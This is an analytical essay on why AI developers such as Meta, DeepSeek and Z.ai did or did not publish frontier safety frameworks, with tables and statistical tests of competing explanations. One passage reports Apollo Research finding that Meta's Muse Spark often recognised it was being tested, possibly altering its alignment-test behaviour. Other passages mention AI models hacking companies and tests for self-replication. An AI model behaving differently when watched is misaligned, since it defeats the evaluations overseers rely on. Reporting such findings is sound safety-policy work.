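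### The case for openness and the case for a release rule

Open-weight developers argue that openness makes AI safer. In a July 2026 internal memo, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, wrote that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. Popa points out that Tang wrote this while Chinese officials were considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models.

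Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a related argument in August. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. He also wants American open models to compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, quotes him as saying that restricting foreign open models would not be an effective solution. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he told readers that "it would be a mistake to restrict" open-source AI generally.

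Part of this case is strong. Researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission, and a small company can use it to find security holes in its own software. Closed models also concentrate power in a few companies, which has its own dangers. The case is weaker for biological weapons, because defenders can patch software in days but can't protect people from a pathogen that quickly.

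Critics think Zuckerberg underestimates the risks. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three occasions on which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy, thinks Beijing may decide that the most advanced models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form" (Shen, 2026).

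But even if Tang and Zuckerberg are right, their arguments don't justify having no framework. They are reasons to release most models, and a company can accept them and still state which test results would make it withhold a model. Meta already had a framework when Zuckerberg made his case. Tang's appeal to oversight is arguably a reason to publish such a rule, since outsiders can't oversee a decision without knowing how the company makes it.

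Releasing open weights also makes a published rule more important, because the developer has only one chance to get the decision right and must rely almost entirely on tests it runs before release.

Those tests are not always reliable. The evaluator Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark shortly before its launch in April 2026 and found that it had the highest rate of recognizing that it was being tested of any model Apollo had observed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says this may have affected the model's behavior in a small subset of alignment tests, none of them related to dangerous abilities. Meta decided the problem was not serious enough to delay the launch. That decision is easier to defend for a hosted model, which Meta could still correct, than for one that people can download.

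### Did companies publish when they began to withhold models?

If releasing open weights were the main obstacle to publishing a framework, companies should publish one around the time they stop releasing the weights of their strongest models. Meta is the best test because it changed its strategy twice.

| Date | Release strategy | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Releasing Llama weights | First version |
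| April 2025 | Opens Llama 4 Maverick | |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg says Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" | |
| April 2026 | Launches Muse Spark as a closed model | Second version |
| August 2026 | Opens the smaller Muse Glimmer and promises to open Muse Spark 1.2 | |
| September 2026 | Releases the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 | |
| October 2026 | Opens Muse Spark 1.2 | |

Meta published its framework in February 2025, fourteen months before it launched a closed flagship model. Two months after publishing, it was still releasing its most capable model with open weights. The first public sign of a change was Zuckerberg's remark in July 2025, reported by Fortune (2025). In December, Bloomberg's sources said Meta planned to make future models closed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026). Meta might have been considering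 the change privately when it published the framework, but there is no firm evidence that it was.

Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described Muse Spark as a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy, and Meta published the second version of its framework the same month. But that version revised an existing framework, and a revision was due anyway. Meta says in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* that it will review the document at least once a year.

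That version treats an open release as one of several ways to deploy a model. If a model's risk is high, Meta must reduce it to "moderate or lower" before deployment, using safeguards suited to how people will get the model. A model could therefore be safe enough for Meta's own app but not for download. In April, Meta judged Muse Spark to be within safe margins "given its deployment context", partly because of protections built into the surrounding system. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* limits its conclusion to use within Meta AI. That conclusion doesn't show whether the model would have passed as an open release, or whether safety was why Meta kept it closed.

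Meta has only partly returned to releasing the weights of its best models. In August it promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.3, in early September (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*), and released the 1.2 weights in October (PyTorch, 2026, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*).

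Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training and found that it met the framework's thresholds for release. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers, so users don't need a data center, whose operator might notice misuse. Under its framework, Meta promises to promptly update a model's report when a closed model becomes open. Meta published detailed results in a model card but said the full evaluation report would be available "soon". People could therefore download the weights before they could read the full report, and Meta could not have taken the weights back if the report had raised new concerns.

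Withholding models and publishing a framework were not closely linked at other companies either. Nvidia published a framework while continuing to release weights. Alibaba was keeping its strongest model closed at the Paris deadline but published no framework. MiniMax withheld some of M4's abilities in December 2026 but still had no framework. DeepSeek comes closest to showing a link, since its policy includes conditions for withholding weights, but it has not named a model that it withheld.

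## Capacity, home government or business model: testing the explanations

Whether a developer openly releases its strongest model is a poor predictor of whether it published a framework. By December 2025, 44% of the developers that openly released their strongest model had published one, compared with 56% of those with few or no open models. If capacity or pressure from the home government mattered more, there should be evidence of it in which developers published, when they published and what prompted the late ones to do so.

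| Explanation | Who publishes | When | What would change a holdout's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Companies with money and safety specialists | After hiring, raising money or getting outside help | Staff, money or a ready-made template |
| Home government | Companies whose government asks for a framework | Around that government's requests and deadlines | A request or a law from that government |
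| Business model | Companies that sell access to closed models | When they start withholding their best models | A move to closed models, or customers who ask for a framework |

### Money and specialists

The best argument for the capacity explanation is that a framework takes little work to write and a lot to carry out. The specialists who run the tests are scarce. A company without them might decide not to promise tests it can't run, and California can now penalize a large developer for breaking such a promise. On this view, a missing framework could be a sign of honesty. Inflection fits this explanation well, because it had lost most of its staff two months before it signed in Seoul.

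A lack of money clearly does not explain why other companies had no framework. Magic published one when it had 23 employees, while Samsung, IBM, Alibaba and ByteDance, each with annual revenue in the tens of billions of dollars, had none on METR's list in December 2025. Apple, which is even richer, came last when Wang and colleagues scored companies on their White House commitments.

Specialist staff might explain more than money does, but the few companies with public information on both don't line up as expected.

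| Company | Safety staff | Framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several research teams, including one that attacks its own models | Yes |
| Magic | 23 employees in the whole company | Yes |
| xAI | No evidence of a meaningful team | Yes |
| Z.ai | Ten or more technical staff | No |
| Alibaba | One team for its Qwen models and another for security | No |

The entries for Anthropic, xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba come from the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence runs to June 2026, so xAI may have had more safety staff when it wrote its framework. Z.ai's team also works on filters and jailbreaks, and ten people who do that work can't necessarily run a biology test. Even so, xAI's case shows that a company can publish a framework with few safety staff if it is willing to publish a weak one.

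A company can also get outside help. METR and SaferAI helped G42, and METR commented on Amazon's draft. METR has published two example frameworks online and invites developers to ask for help, yet the same page lists six signatories that had published nothing. They could have adapted a template in weeks. Some may have lacked the staff to carry out the tests, but METR's template for companies behind the frontier postpones most of that testing.

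Capacity seems to affect how good a framework is more than whether one exists. In the institute's July 2026 framework grades, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. One would expect roughly that order from the size of their safety research, though the same reviewers judged both the frameworks and the teams.

### Three ways a home government can matter

Governments can license a company's products, buy them, or block their export, so a company has good reason to publish what its home government wants to see. But "home-government pressure" covers three situations, and a company would behave differently in each.

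A government may press companies to publish, as the White House and the UK government did in 2023, or require it by law, as California later did. It may be indifferent, in which case a company loses nothing at home by not publishing. Or it may require companies to show their test results to officials instead, which leaves them little reason to show the results to anyone else.

Pressure from the US government doesn't fit the dates very well. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia all published their first frameworks in the next ten weeks, just after the federal government had become less interested. The deadline they met was set at a summit in South Korea, which that country hosted with Britain, and 18 of the 20 signatories were based in neither country.

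Developers can also easily ignore an official invitation. In February 2025 the G7 countries launched a voluntary scheme in which AI developers answer a long questionnaire about their safety practices and the answers go online. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had submitted answers and that Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, had not.

China is the clearest case of rules replacing published frameworks. Zhang and colleagues note that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for AI early-warning and emergency-response systems. These are systems for the state to run, and the official safety benchmark that Chen describes is also a state measure.

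By mid-2026, Chinese developers had another reason to wait before publishing a framework. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. Webster argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing wants openness and control equally and hadn't yet decided how to balance them. Xi asked for both in a speech in Shanghai that July. A company that published its own conditions for releasing weights during those months might have had to rewrite them when the official ones arrived. But this can't explain why Z.ai missed a deadline in February 2025.

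The three situations also need different remedies. If a government is indifferent, a request might be enough. If its rules have companies report privately instead of publishing, they will probably keep doing so until the rules require publication.

### The signatories by country

The figures for the twenty signatories at the end of 2025 look like good evidence that the home country matters.

| Home country | Signatories | Published | Share |
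|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Canada, France, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| China | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Eight of the twenty companies had no framework, including all three Chinese companies. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability of that result if nationality made no difference. There are 1,140 ways to choose three companies from the twenty and 56 ways to choose three from the eight without a framework, so the probability is 56/1140, or about 0.049. This is just under 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

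The result is fragile, because small and reasonable changes to the calculation move it a long way.

| Change to the calculation | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56/1140 | 0.05 |
| Count IBM and Samsung as publishers | 20/1140 | 0.02 |
| Count only frameworks with capability thresholds | 165/1140 | 0.14 |
| Leave out the three companies that published before Seoul | 56/680 | 0.08 |
| Use only the sixteen original signatories | 6/16 | 0.38 |
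| Suppose one of the three Chinese companies had published | 308/1140 | 0.27 |

The test also assumes that each company made its decision independently. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI share a regulator and a set of national rules. If a single cause determined all three decisions, they count as one observation. That would leave 18 cases, six of them without a framework, and the chance of drawing one of those six would be a third.

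A more basic problem is that nobody chose the comparison in advance. China against the rest stands out because the table already shows that no Chinese signatory published. Other ways of dividing the companies give similarly low probabilities. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, published, compared with six of the fourteen other signatories. If the twelve publishers were distributed at random among the twenty signatories, the chance of all six members being among them would be 924/38,760, or 0.02. Comparing American companies with all others gives 0.04. Anyone who tries enough comparisons will find one below 0.05 in almost any table.

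All three Chinese signatories also release open weights, at least for their weaker models, so nationality and business model overlap. One way to allow for this is to compare only signatories that were releasing open-weight language models when they published their first framework, or at the Paris deadline if they published none. That excludes OpenAI, which released its gpt-oss models long after its framework. Seven of the ten remaining companies from outside China had published: Meta, Nvidia, G42, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and xAI. If country made no difference, the chance that none of the three Chinese companies would have published is 20/286, or 0.07. The gap between Chinese companies and the others hardly shrinks, which suggests that open weights are not the main reason for it, but thirteen companies are too few to settle the question.

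Adding companies that never signed makes the result look much stronger, but it mixes the effect of being Chinese with the effect of having no deadline. With Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek included, none of seven Chinese developers had a framework at the end of 2025, against 12 of 17 others. The probability of such a split would be about 0.002 if home country made no difference. However, the safety commitments those four companies signed in China set no date for publishing a framework.

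### How an empty cell breaks a Cox model

The zero for China is also what sends a Cox model's estimate to minus infinity, and the order of publication shows how.

Let r be the rate at which a Chinese signatory publishes, as a multiple of the rate for any other signatory. Just after Seoul, 14 non-Chinese and three Chinese signatories had yet to publish. Under the model, each non-Chinese company had a 1/(14 + 3r) chance of publishing next. Naver published next, leaving 13 non-Chinese companies, each with a chance of 1/(13 + 3r), and so on until the ninth publication, when the chance was 1/(6 + 3r). Multiplying the nine chances gives the likelihood, which measures how well a value of r fits the record. The best estimate is the value of r with the highest likelihood.

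| r | Likelihood, as a share of its upper limit |
|---|---|
| 1 (same rate as others) | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0 (never publishes) | 1 |

Every factor in the likelihood grows as r shrinks, so the likelihood is highest at r = 0. The model's coefficient is the logarithm of r, which has no finite value there. Statistical software usually stops at a large negative number with an enormous margin of error. Analysts can get a finite estimate by penalizing extreme values, but with no Chinese publications in the data, that estimate depends heavily on the penalty they choose.

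DeepSeek's 12-page policy is enough to change this result. If the group also includes Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, time is counted from Seoul for all of them, and nobody else in the group published in 2026, then DeepSeek's is the tenth publication. It multiplies the likelihood by r/(5 + 7r), which is zero when r is zero. The likelihood now peaks at about r = 0.14, so the estimate changes from Chinese developers never publishing to their publishing at about a seventh of the rate of others.

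### Companies from the same country

Pairs of companies from one country are more informative than these totals, because they hold the home government constant.

Naver and Samsung both signed in Seoul, at a summit their own government was hosting. Naver published its framework within four weeks. Samsung, the far larger company, released a framework for AI on its devices that leaves out severe risks. Neither had released the weights of its strongest model, so government pressure, money and open weights don't explain the difference between them. Their products do. Naver was selling a general-purpose model to foreign governments and companies, so it had customers to reassure, whereas Samsung was putting small models into phones.

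South Korean rules may later have had the opposite effect from the one the home-government explanation predicts. When Naver rewrote its framework in July 2026, it dropped severe risks and took its high-impact fields from Korean law. The law may have shifted the company's attention to different risks, though Naver gives other reasons for the change.

In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published its framework on time and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. The institute is government-funded, so if the Emirati government had wanted developers to publish frameworks, the institute would have been the easiest one to persuade. Both developers release open weights, and both were behind the frontier. G42 differed in that it depended on American chips and investment.

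DeepSeek and MiniMax, both Chinese start-ups with open-weight models, are the most closely matched pair. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that both had completed registration and could release models openly and license them overseas. On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy for all its future releases and MiniMax restricted a single model, although MiniMax, not DeepSeek, had promised a framework. If Chinese rules alone determined who publishes, the two companies should have acted alike.

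### Foreign governments and suppliers

The case of G42 suggests that the government explanation works better if the relevant government is whichever one the company needs something from. This version also fits Cohere, which wanted to sell to American federal agencies, and Naver, which was looking for customers abroad. In all three cases, a framework could help the company with a particular buyer, supplier or licensing office.

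This version also fails in some cases. Mistral sells across Europe, signed the EU's Code of Practice and has raised money from a Dutch supplier to the chip industry, but has no known framework. The EU's rules let it send a framework to officials without publishing it, so Europe may have unintentionally created a version of the Chinese arrangement. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had taken no public position on the Code when the institute checked in June 2026, though people in Europe could download their models.

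China's draft export controls put a different pressure on companies that release weights. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft wouldn't restrict foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, even if the model was on the controlled list. It would cover transferring the model or running it on servers overseas. DeepSeek's policy also separates hosted services from downloadable weights. That may be a response to the draft, but the two channels carry different risks, so any careful developer would have reason to treat them separately.

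### Beliefs, distance from the frontier, law and peers

The beliefs of a company's leaders explain well which developers published first. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all warned publicly of extinction before any government set a deadline. Beliefs explain the later record poorly. Z.ai's chief executive signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, yet the company had no framework. None of the corporate leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it, though several employees did, and all three companies had revised their frameworks.

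Distance from the frontier explains who published slightly better. Eight signatories were well behind it: Naver, Magic, G42, Cohere, Inflection, IBM, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. Four of them published (50%), compared with eight of the other twelve (67%). But distance doesn't explain why Mistral and Z.ai, which were not well behind, didn't publish, or why half the companies that were well behind did.

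American and European laws came too late to explain why most companies first published frameworks, but they may explain why companies kept them. Five companies published fuller versions, which the institute links to approaching legal deadlines.

The explanation that companies imitate their peers has better support. Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had the six highest scores on the White House commitments. The forum has published a guide to what a framework should contain, and its members meet, share information about threats and can see who is lagging. It had no Chinese or European members. But companies already inclined to take severe risks seriously are also likely to join such a body, so membership might be a sign of that inclination and have no effect of its own.

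DeepSeek may have been responding to its peers. 刘 places DeepSeek's policy alongside OpenAI's 18 November account of how it manages risk from training to deployment, and Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. But DeepSeek had by then commissioned an outside assessment of its own model, so it was probably already working on the subject.

### What DeepSeek's publication does to each explanation

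DeepSeek's circumstances changed in several ways in the seven weeks before it published. Beijing proposed the export controls on 16 October. State-affiliated media announced DeepSeek's clearance on 22 October, and in the same week DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Each explanation fits one of these events.

The money is the least convincing explanation. DeepSeek had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking long before, and writing a policy that borrows its red-line categories from the Shanghai framework doesn't require $15 billion. Investors may have asked for better risk management, but then the cause would be their pressure, not the capacity their money bought.

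DeepSeek published its policy while China's rules were still in force, which disproves the strict version of the home-government explanation, in which those rules make a company framework pointless. A looser version could still be true, in which Chinese companies started to write about severe risks once officials did. The export clearance supports this version less than it seems to, because DeepSeek already had the clearance six weeks before publishing and so didn't need a policy to get it, though it may have wanted to keep it.

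The strict version of the business-model explanation also fails. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that DeepSeek's policy opens by committing the company to open weights, and the company still releases them mainly under a licence that allows almost any use. DeepSeek kept its business model and wrote a framework to suit it, with limits that loosen as rivals release stronger models.

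Comparing the explanations as simple rules shows how much each one adds. A rule is correct about a signatory if it predicts whether that company had a framework in December 2025. The revenue rule treats G42, which doesn't publish its accounts, as below the revenue threshold.

| Rule | Correct, out of 20 | Predicts that DeepSeek publishes? |
|---|---|---|
| Every company publishes | 12 | Yes |
| Companies with over $5 billion in yearly revenue publish | 12 | No |
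| Companies that keep their strongest model closed publish | 12 | No |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum publish | 14 | No |
| American companies publish | 15 | No |
| All companies except Chinese ones publish | 15 | No |

Revenue and open weights predict publication no better than assuming that every company published. Nationality does best, but it gets only three more companies right than that assumption does, and both nationality rules were written with knowledge of which companies had published. Both also failed to predict the next company's first publication. Nationality can't explain why DeepSeek published but MiniMax didn't, or why G42 published but the Technology Innovation Institute didn't. In those cases, knowing whom each company was trying to satisfy at the time helps more, but outsiders usually can't see that.
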